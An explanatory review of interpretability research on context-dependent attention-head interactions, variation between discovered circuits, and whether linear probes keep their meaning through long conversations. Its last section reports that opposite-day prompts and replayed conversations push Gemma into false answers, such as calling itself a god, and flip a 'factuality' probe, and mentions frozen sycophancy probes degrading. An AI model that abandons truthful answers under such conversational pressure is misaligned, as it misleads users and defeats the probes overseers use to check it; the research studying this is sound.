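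Importance and influence are the two measures introduced with the links example. A site's importance is the damage done by replacing its output with its average. An earlier head's influence on a later site is how far the site moves per unit of push to the head. The experimenters push along a direction that separates the two questions, after removing the part of it that separates true answers from false ones. They find a direction for the later site in the same way and measure the site's position along it, in standard deviations. If the site ends up at 0.05 after a push of two standard deviations up and at −0.03 after a push of two down, it has moved 0.08 over a range of four, so the influence is 0.02.

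Three heads and one residual site give six influences and four importances. Treating each set as a vector $\mathbf{v}$, the change between questions is the angle

$$\theta = \arccos \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{path}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{path}} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{direct}} \rVert}.$$

The angle reflects only the pattern. If every influence doubled, it would be zero.

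### Influence and importance

The influences differed between the two questions in all five models. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing from the path question to the direct-link question raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.011 to 0.024 and lowered its influence on the residual site from 0.045 to 0.035. Its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to nearly zero. In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2, though not always in the same direction or at the same later site. The differences are clear, but the influences themselves are small. In Falcon, shifting H1 by one standard deviation moved the later sites by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

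Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence profiles rotate more than importance profiles in the four models where they measured both. That finding depends heavily on the residual site. By layer 34, the residual vector at the last token holds most of the information behind the model's upcoming answer, so replacing it does far more damage than replacing any one head. The residual site's entry accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of every importance profile. Each profile therefore lies almost entirely along the same axis and can hardly rotate, even when its other entries change. In Gemma, the damage from replacing the residual site fell from 8.0 logits under the path question to 3.3 under the direct-link question, yet the importance profile turned by only 4°.

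The first column of the table shows how much further the influence profile turned than the importance profile. The other two columns show the angle each profile turned through, calculated without the residual site.

| Model | All sites: influence minus importance | Heads only: influence | Heads only: importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
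| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

When only heads were included, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and the uncertainty intervals for all four differences include zero. So there is good evidence that influence changes with the question, but not that it generally changes more than importance does. Gemma had the largest gap when all sites were included, but with only heads, its influence and importance both barely rotated.

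The choice of models and heads may also make the general result look slightly stronger than it is. During development, Mohapatra and Bassett picked models partly for their performance on graph questions and for having heads that measurably contributed to the answer.

### Changing one fact

Mohapatra and Bassett next tested what the model does with a particular fact. They ran reference prompts that differed only in whether one link was present, and saved the difference in the residual vectors across the statement of that link. They then added this difference to the same statement in another run, before layer 12, under each question. In Gemma, this moved the answer by 13 to 17 logits more when the question depended on that link than when it didn't. In Qwen, it moved the answer by 36 to 52 logits more.

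Any model that answers both questions correctly must show some gap of this kind, so it was more useful to test where the gap arises. The experimenters left the altered fact in place and restored the activations after the question to their original values. For the first link in Gemma, this cut the gap from 13.1 to 6.4 logits, while random changes of the same size left it at 13.3. In Qwen, it removed nearly all of the gap. The altered fact therefore affected the answer largely through the positions after the question, as expected if the question determines what those positions read from the facts.

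### Switching the question from inside

The comparisons so far use prompts whose questions are worded differently. To remove that difference, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the written question fixed and edited the model's activations. They numbered the facts and used two questions that differ by a single digit, one asking whether the link in fact 1 is present and the other asking the same about fact 2. They averaged the difference in activations between the two questions to get a task vector, like the ones researchers have made from examples. In the prompts used to build it, facts 1 and 2 were either both present or both absent, so that the vector wouldn't simply encode an answer.

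They added the vector before layer 12, from the digit to the end of the prompt. Gemma and Qwen then each answered the unwritten question on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers. Both models kept the right answer on all 512 prompts where the answers agreed, and random edits of the same size changed no answers. In Gemma, the edit moved the written question's answer from 9.0 logits ahead to 9.0 behind.

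The heads' responses to the facts switched as well. With "fact 1" still in the written question, the mean squared distance that each head's output moved when one fact changed was, before and after the edit:

| Model and head | Response to fact 1 | Response to fact 2 | Response to fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
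| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

Fact 2's share of Gemma H3's total response rose by 97 percentage points. The raw values rule out a collapse in the response to fact 1 as the only cause.

The same shift appeared across the network. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head from −1 to 1, where 1 means the head responded only to the fact in the written question before the edit and only to the other fact after it. Median scores rose with depth, and in the last third or so of the layers after the edit, the median head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

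This is strong evidence that the same heads come to respond to different facts. It is less clear whether their function changes. H1 to H3 were chosen from the heads whose outputs best separated prompts with true answers from prompts with false ones. A head whose output indicates whether the requested link is present would respond to fact 1 under one question and to fact 2 under the other, with no change in its function. The table fits this reading well, since each head's response to the newly relevant fact is within 5% of its earlier response to the old one. Most of the change might happen upstream, where the model selects which fact to pass on.

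The Othello probes raise the same difficulty, since a direction would seem to flip with every turn if labelled "black" but not if labelled "mine". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its own experiments. Both of its tasks end in yes or no, so heads that work for both may be processing the answer rather than the evidence. Comparing the directions of the responses in the table, as well as their sizes, would help settle the question here.

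The edit also moved the heads' six influences on one another towards their normal values under the other question, closing 93% of the squared distance in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

Yet none of the tested heads accounts for much of the switch in the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the edit in place and returned H2 or H3 alone to its output from the unedited run. After subtracting the effect of random changes, this reversed 1.1% and 1.6% of the shift in Gemma, and 0.6% and 1.4% in Qwen. An even split among Gemma's 672 heads would be 0.15% each, so these heads aren't negligible. But a head can switch almost entirely from one fact to another while the answer barely depends on it, probably because many other components carry the same information. H3's 97-point change is therefore a very poor measure of its role in the answer.

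### Predicting a later head's response

If the edit really changes how H2 affects H3, measurements from one state should predict H3 poorly in the other. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 up and down along two directions, one for each fact that a question could ask about. Let the column vector $\mathbf{a}_k$ be the resulting difference in H2's output and $\mathbf{b}_k$ the difference in H3's. Together these give a response map,

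$$M = \frac12\left(\frac{\mathbf{b}_1 \mathbf{a}_1^{\top}}{\mathbf{a}_1 \cdot \mathbf{a}_1} + \frac{\mathbf{b}_2 \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}}{\mathbf{a}_2 \cdot \mathbf{a}_2}\right),$$

which turns any change $\mathbf{d}$ in H2 into a predicted change $M\mathbf{d}$ in H3. To see how one term works, suppose a push changes H2 by $(2,0)$ and H3 by $(1,3)$. That term, before the halving, predicts that a change of $(4,0)$ in H2 will change H3 by $(2,6)$.

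Each prompt has two maps, one from the unedited run and one from the edited run. The experimenters replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different. They then compared two predictions of what H3 would do, one using the map for the current state (edited or unedited) and one using the average of the two maps. The map for the current state had 53.6% less squared error than the average in Gemma and 5.0% less in Qwen.

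A third baseline predicts that H3 won't change at all. In Gemma, the matching map's error was 18% of this baseline's error, and the averaged map's was 39%. In Qwen, the figures were 81% and 85%. So in Gemma, a simple linear map captures most of what passes from H2 to H3, and that map clearly depends on the model's state. In Qwen, neither map predicts much of the change in H3, and knowing the state helps only slightly.

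The maps also come from the same prompts they predict, so each new prompt needs its own measurements. Mohapatra and Bassett leave open whether a map from one set of prompts would work on others, which would be necessary to forecast the effect of an intervention.

In a final experiment, even the question stays the same. The model must judge whether two links are both present. The first link starts out absent, so the answer is false, and adding that link would make the answer true only if the second link is present. The experimenters added the same vector, representing the arrival of the first link, to H2's output both with and without the second link. The squared response in H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the second link was present as when it was absent.

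This is the most direct test of whether a fixed change in one head has a different effect downstream, but also the narrowest. It used versions of Gemma and Qwen that Mohapatra and Bassett had fine-tuned on graph questions, so the results may not hold for the released models. The result in Gemma came entirely from one of the two links. After subtracting the effect of random vectors, the response to the other link was slightly weaker when that link could decide the answer.

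All these prompts are short lists of explicit facts with single-token answers, so it is clear exactly which fact is relevant. In ordinary text, relevance may depend on several statements and some reasoning in between, and nobody has run the equivalent test there. The example prompts also put the facts before the question. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that if the question came first, the model might mark the relevant facts as it read them, which would change what later heads have to do.

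### The comparison with brains

Mohapatra and Bassett take the idea of measuring interactions from neuroscience, where researchers have long asked how the same brain regions can serve many tasks. In *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (2013), which they cite, Cole, Reynolds and colleagues scanned people performing 64 tasks built by combining 12 rules. In one task, people pressed with their left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for two words. For each pair of 264 regions, Cole and colleagues measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in the two regions rises and falls together, and then how much it varied between tasks. Connectivity varied most for a network of frontal and parietal regions, which scored 0.40 on this measure, compared with 0.36 for the whole brain.

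Other studies give reasons not to overstate such shifts. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) analysed many hours of scans from nine people. Connectivity patterns from different people doing different tasks had a similarity of 0.56 (a transformed correlation). Similarity was 0.52 higher when the patterns came from the same person, and another 0.26 higher when that person was also doing the same task. It was 0.04 higher when different people did the same task. *The fronto‐parietal network is not a flexible hub during naturalistic cognition* directly challenges the 2013 result.

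The language-model results may have a similar balance of stability and change. Qwen's heads had the largest rotation in influence, at 31°, but the two profiles still had a cosine similarity of 0.86. The experiments covered only two questions and a handful of sites, so they can't show how much of the interaction among heads stays the same across tasks in general.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the measurements mean. Functional connectivity is a correlation, and two brain regions that both become active when a task starts will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Researchers try to correct for this by first removing the average response to the task, as in *The Brain’s Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior*. Influence is measured by intervening, so it doesn't have this problem. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026),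 which applies measures of connectivity to attention heads, treats the comparison with brains as purely methodological.

Intervention also helps determine whether context changes how a network processes its inputs or changes the inputs themselves, a question that recordings have left unresolved. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted a model of each kind to activity in monkeys that had to use different information in different contexts. The models fitted the recordings equally well, even though the second changed the inputs only slightly. In a transformer, an experimenter can separate the two possibilities by adding an identical vector to the same head in both contexts. When this was done in the experiment with the fine-tuned models, the later head's response still differed.

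## When two prompts yield different circuits, are the mechanisms different?

The graph-fact experiments tracked the same few heads across two questions. Many other studies run an automated search for a whole circuit on each kind of prompt and compare the results. The circuits usually differ, even when a person would call the task the same. The model may solve the two prompts in different ways. But these searches can also return different circuits for two samples of the same kind of prompt, so a difference alone is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

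### How a search finds a circuit

An automated search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feedforward layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can take its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The search requires pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (clean) and "The key on the cabinet" (corrupted). It also requires a measure of how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's answer, "are".

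Patching each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt takes a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. For the edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is $(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$. Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. The loss $L$ rises as the model's preference for the right answer falls.

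This estimate can miss an important edge. Suppose an edge carries a single number $a$, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is $-a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and stays at $-1$ after that. Corrupting the edge raises the loss by 1. But the gradient at $a=2$ is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique known as integrated gradients:

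$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. With five steps, and $a$ growing in proportion to the input, $a$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is $-1$ at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so it averages $-0.4$. The score is $(0-2)\times(-0.4) = 0.8$, which is close to the true effect of 1.

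The search keeps the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and drops any that lead nowhere. To check the result, the experimenter runs the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit $C$ carries its corrupted value. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{M_C - M_\varnothing}{M_{\text{full}} - M_\varnothing},$$

where $M$ is the preference for the right answer with the circuit alone, with the full model, or with everything corrupted ($\varnothing$). If these are 3, 4 and $-1$ logits, faithfulness is 0.8.

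### How much overlap to expect

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 40 have 160 distinct edges in total, so they score $40/160 = 0.25$, although each contains 40% of the other's edges.

A score like this needs a chance baseline and a ceiling. Two random 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share 0.3 edges on average, but two random circuits that each kept 30% of a model's edges would have a similarity of about 0.18. The ceiling is the similarity between circuits from two samples of the same kind of prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this for models that rate text. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for differently worded instructions had a similarity of 0.75, while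 circuits from two halves of the original data had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.70. So rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did. Across the models and tasks tested, also renaming the prompt's field labels lowered similarity by a further 0.10 to 0.25.

Some of the variation between circuits from different samples comes from the scoring formula. Integrated gradients multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, even if most of the change happened where the gradient was small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step. With this weighting, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as they did with integrated gradients.

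Even a well-measured overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether one can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running each task's circuit on other tasks. One task was naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), and another was naming the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it.

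Sharing whole components is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating the heads and feedforward layers in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating those in another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but also varied more within it.

### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

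A transfer test takes a circuit found on one kind of prompt and measures its faithfulness on another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports such tests on 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variants changed the number of people in a story, for example, or turned active sentences into passive ones. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. Transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful on the variant than the variant's own circuit, by more than the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts.

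| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, a task where the model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to recall one item. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

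One-way transfer is weak evidence for different mechanisms. In one Llama example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, while the circuit for two numbers failed on three. The longer sum may just need extra steps. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much stronger evidence. But the noise estimate doesn't include variation between repeated searches, so a second search on new prompts would be a useful check.

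In the entity-binding task, Qwen's circuit for recalling the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. Edge similarity fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied mostly on position at both ends of a list and less so in the middle. If the circuits reflected only how much the model relied on position, the circuits for the first and eighth items should be more similar than they are. Much of the difference between circuits may come from which position they handle rather than how the model retrieves an item.

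Rai and colleagues also show that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. A circuit for addition scored $-0.17$ on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. Searching on an even mixture of the two tasks produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts therefore can't show that the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

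### Sentence templates

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that express the same task through different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on two other tasks.

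Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. As the weights became sparser, the overlap between circuits for different templates rose, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may just have been reusing more of their parts across all tasks.

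Sampling noise does not easily explain the near-zero overlap between the groups, since circuits within a template were mostly very similar. But the main evidence is overlap, and Wu and colleagues' argument also requires transfer tests. Without them, the two groups could still be different subsets of one redundant mechanism.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), looks more closely at what changes. Their method traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. It splits a head's attention score into pairs of directions,

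$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j),$$

where the numbers $\sigma_k$ and the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ come from the head's query and key matrices. (The formula leaves out scaling and position encoding.) What an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method removes the strongest signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become the edges of the circuit.

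On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small's circuits split into two clusters according to which name came first, and the 15 wordings had no clear effect. Pythia-160M's clusters followed the wording instead. In GPT-2 small, the same name-mover head appeared in both clusters, but the signals it received in each were very different and had a negative cosine similarity. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, Kelly, comes second. Four earlier heads marked it with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", which helped the name-mover head pick out that name. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

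Franco and colleagues interpret this as two ways of finding the right name. But a single mechanism could also produce the negative similarity. In *Talking Heads*, for example, the sign of one direction determined which name a mover head avoided. If the model always uses that direction, reversing the order of the names should reverse the signal. The feature descriptions suggest that more than the sign changes, but Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

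### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that drew on all of them.

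The circuit-search method ACDC was run three times per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC patches edges one at a time and removes an edge if patching it hardly changes the output.

In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, which suggests some specialisation by frequency. In the largest model, similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. But the apparently specialised parts were unstable across repeated searches. Of the edges found in only one condition, about 1% appeared in all three searches for that condition.

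To see what those edges do, the team added them to a core of edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. A larger core of edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

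A shared core that works on every band doesn't settle whether the mechanisms are the same, since a circuit can combine two mechanisms. Circuits found on a single band are a better test because the search used no data from the other bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. By Rai and colleagues' standard, this result would probably count as one-way transfer.

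Circuits also had a small but statistically reliable advantage on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, and they conclude that the original ablation method caused it. But zeros reduced the larger models' circuits to near-chance accuracy, which would make any advantage hard to detect.

Repeated searches on the same band provide clearer evidence. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet across the models, a circuit from one search was on average 99.0 to 101.7% as accurate on another search's data as on its own. So most of a circuit can change without any measurable effect on what it does. Similarly, a shared set of entrainment heads worked about as well as the sets found for each relation.

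The team also ran interchange interventions. They patched the residual vector at the last position of a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. In models with at least 160 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and patches between bands worked as well as patches within one. But these figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which in some models was the last or nearly the last. By then, the vector probably contains little more than the upcoming answer. Two quite different mechanisms that ended in the same format would also pass this test.

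To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the table on feedforward layers. Circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore find separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though partial differences in ordinary models could be harder to detect.

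When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in it, not only the edges that the search selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the core found in all five conditions, its accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. A transfer test that keeps whole components can therefore succeed largely because of connections outside the circuit.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later components make up for part of an ablated one, makes it hard to say whether a head matters more in one context than in another. Suppose that in both contexts head A adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and head B adds 0.5. In the first context, B's contribution rises to 2 when A is ablated, so the logit falls by only 0.5. In the second, B's contribution stays at 0.5, so the logit falls by 2. Head A seems four times as important in the second context, although it contributes the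 same amount in both and only B's response to the ablation differs.

Self-repair can also produce different circuits from one mechanism. Suppose the intact model relies mainly on component A, and component B takes over when A is removed. A search that tests A first will remove it, because B compensates, and must then keep B. A search that tests B first will remove B and keep A. The two circuits may share no edges on the way to the answer, and both may pass every transfer test. Transfer tests can't reveal that the intact model relies mainly on A, because they show only what a circuit can do once the rest of the model is corrupted.

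Gradient scores only partly avoid the problem, because the gradient includes later components' responses to a small change. It helps to measure a head's direct contribution to the logits as well as the effect of ablating it, and to ablate suspected backups together. Bayat Makou and colleagues think redundancy explains much of the variation between their circuits. They can't tell how much arises because the model has several working routes and how much because the search chooses among edges that hardly matter.

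### An early test of the Mary and John circuit

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the Mary and John circuit would still work when the prompt changed. Like Wang and colleagues, they repeated both names, but they tested the circuit as well as the whole model, GPT-2 small. The circuit did better, scoring the right name 2.72 logits above the wrong one, compared with 2.12 for the whole model. When Mary's name appeared three times, the gap was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

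The test method explains this result. In the original circuit, only the second "John" sends information to the heads that detect repetition, because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. The experimenters replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, so the circuit never received the signal that "Mary" was repeated too. One inhibition head attended about equally to the two repeated names in the intact model, but strongly favoured "John" in the circuit.

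Nainani and colleagues then looked for a new circuit for each variant and found the same 26 heads. The circuit for two Marys had 120 edges, including all 110 of the original ones, and the circuit for three had 130. They concluded that the circuit adapts by adding inputs. They built the new circuits by extending the old one, which guarantees a high overlap, but a separate search for important heads found no new ones. GPT-2 small also did better when Mary came first, which fits the later finding that its circuits depend on the order of the names.

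### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different kinds of variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Rai and colleagues changed things that could require different steps, such as how many people a story mentions or which item the question asks for. The studies agree on their most similar tasks. When Rai and colleagues tested completing a repeated sequence, the task closest to copying random words, all nine of their pairs transferred in both directions.

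The two studies disagree more about what a difference means. One treats a gap in one direction as evidence of diversity, and the other treats it as a side effect of circuit size. Failure in both directions is a better standard, if each circuit works on its own prompts and the failure recurs when the search is repeated on new data. Few of the pairs tested so far fail in both directions.

The question is least settled for prompts that use different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found broad transfer, but they changed only the nouns and kept the template fixed. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found almost no overlap between the circuits for different groups of templates. Running transfer tests between those groups would show whether the circuits are interchangeable.

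Even if transfer succeeded, a shared head might receive different information in the two cases. In the graph-fact experiments, heads switched from one fact to another, and the list of edges could stay the same when they did. An experimenter could test for this with an interchange intervention that patches an intermediate signal instead of the final vector. In the Mary and John task, for example, the inhibition heads' output from a prompt with one template could be patched into a prompt with another. If the mover heads then avoided the position that the signal indicated, both templates would be using the same code for position, even if their circuits differed.

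## Do internal features keep their meaning through a long conversation?

Researchers usually fit a probe or steering vector once, on short prompts, and then apply it at any point in a text of any length. This works only if its direction in activation space represents the same thing throughout the text. Long conversations are a good test of this because the model's task, tone and apparent role can all change during them. The same question may produce quite different activations after ten messages than at the start.

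In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 3 27B the same yes/no questions at successive points in a conversation. At the start, one direction in the model's representations separated true answers from false ones. By the end, on questions about the conversation's topic, the false answers scored as more "factual" than the true ones.

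### Fitting a "factuality" direction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", so that "yes" is right about half the time.
2. Show the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already in place as its answer and once with "No", and save the residual vector at that word.
3. Train a classifier on 90% of the questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the weights define the direction.
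4. Put a conversation in front of the questions and apply the same classifier without retraining it.

The margin then measures how well the direction separates the answers:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. Suppose there are two questions. Before the conversation, the right answers score 3 and 1 and the wrong ones score −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 2 = 7. Afterwards, the right answers score −1 and 0 and the wrong ones score 2 and 1, so the margin is −3 − 1 = −4.

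If a conversation only lowered every score by 3, the margin would stay at 7, so a negative margin means the order of the answers has reversed, at least on the questions that weigh most in the sum. Some probes fail less severely, because their scores shift but mostly keep their order. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a frozen probe for sycophancy fell to about 50% accuracy when users challenged the model's answer, yet it still ranked a random pair of responses correctly about 80% of the time. Moving the threshold could fix that probe, but not one whose order has reversed.

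### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies are then false, such as agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. With this prompt, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The separation between true and false answers weakened after the announcement and reversed after the two examples that followed. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

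This could mean, as Lampinen and colleagues also thought, that the classifier had found a direction for "the answer expected here", which matches the true answer in ordinary chats. For their remaining experiments, they trained the classifier on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt and labelled the true answer as factual either way, so the new direction could not depend on whether the model was inverting its answers.

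### Consciousness and chakras

They then tested the new direction on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange in which a different model discusses its own consciousness. The other was a script, written by a language model, in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The experimenters put Gemma's name in both texts and supplied them as if the conversations had already happened, though Gemma had taken part in neither.

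In both cases, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
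| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is no, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem.

The results for generic questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the classifier did best on such questions, and included the target conversations when making that choice. But the same pattern held in nearly all the layers where factuality could be read at all, starting about a third of the way through the model.

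The margin also became negative when the experimenters held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side with small adjustments, so the reversal didn't depend on using someone else's words. Model size seemed to matter. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, though the smallest model may simply make less use of earlier text. Qwen3 14B couldn't serve as a check on these conversations because it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a preceding conversation.

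An unsupervised method did no better. It searches for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions, without needing the right answers. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that scored at least 90% on generic questions. After a conversation, many of these scored at or below chance on questions about its topic, and some did so even on generic questions.

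### Arguments, corrections and stories

The scores can also move back and forth quickly. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's margin on consciousness questions moved in opposite directions depending on whether it was playing the side that claimed consciousness or the side that denied it.

A single exchange could also undo part of the change. At the end of the chakra conversation, the experimenters added a message telling the model it was being evaluated and should report anything problematic in its replies, followed by a reply that did so. The margin on chakra questions moved most of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions also fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the margin may not reliably predict what the model will say.

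Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations had. After the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, the scores for questions about the sun barely changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. Similar claims seem to matter more when the assistant has made them in its own voice.

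### Role, belief or the wrong label?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations reflect the part the model is playing at that moment. The argument and the correction support this, since a lasting change in what the model treats as true shouldn't reverse within a message. The replayed scripts also fit this explanation, because the effect appeared whether or not Gemma had produced the words.

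These results are stronger evidence against a lasting change of belief than against a temporary one. If "belief" means whatever the model treats as true given the text so far, it could also change with every message. The two explanations would then differ mainly in whether some other part of the model still represents the usual answer.

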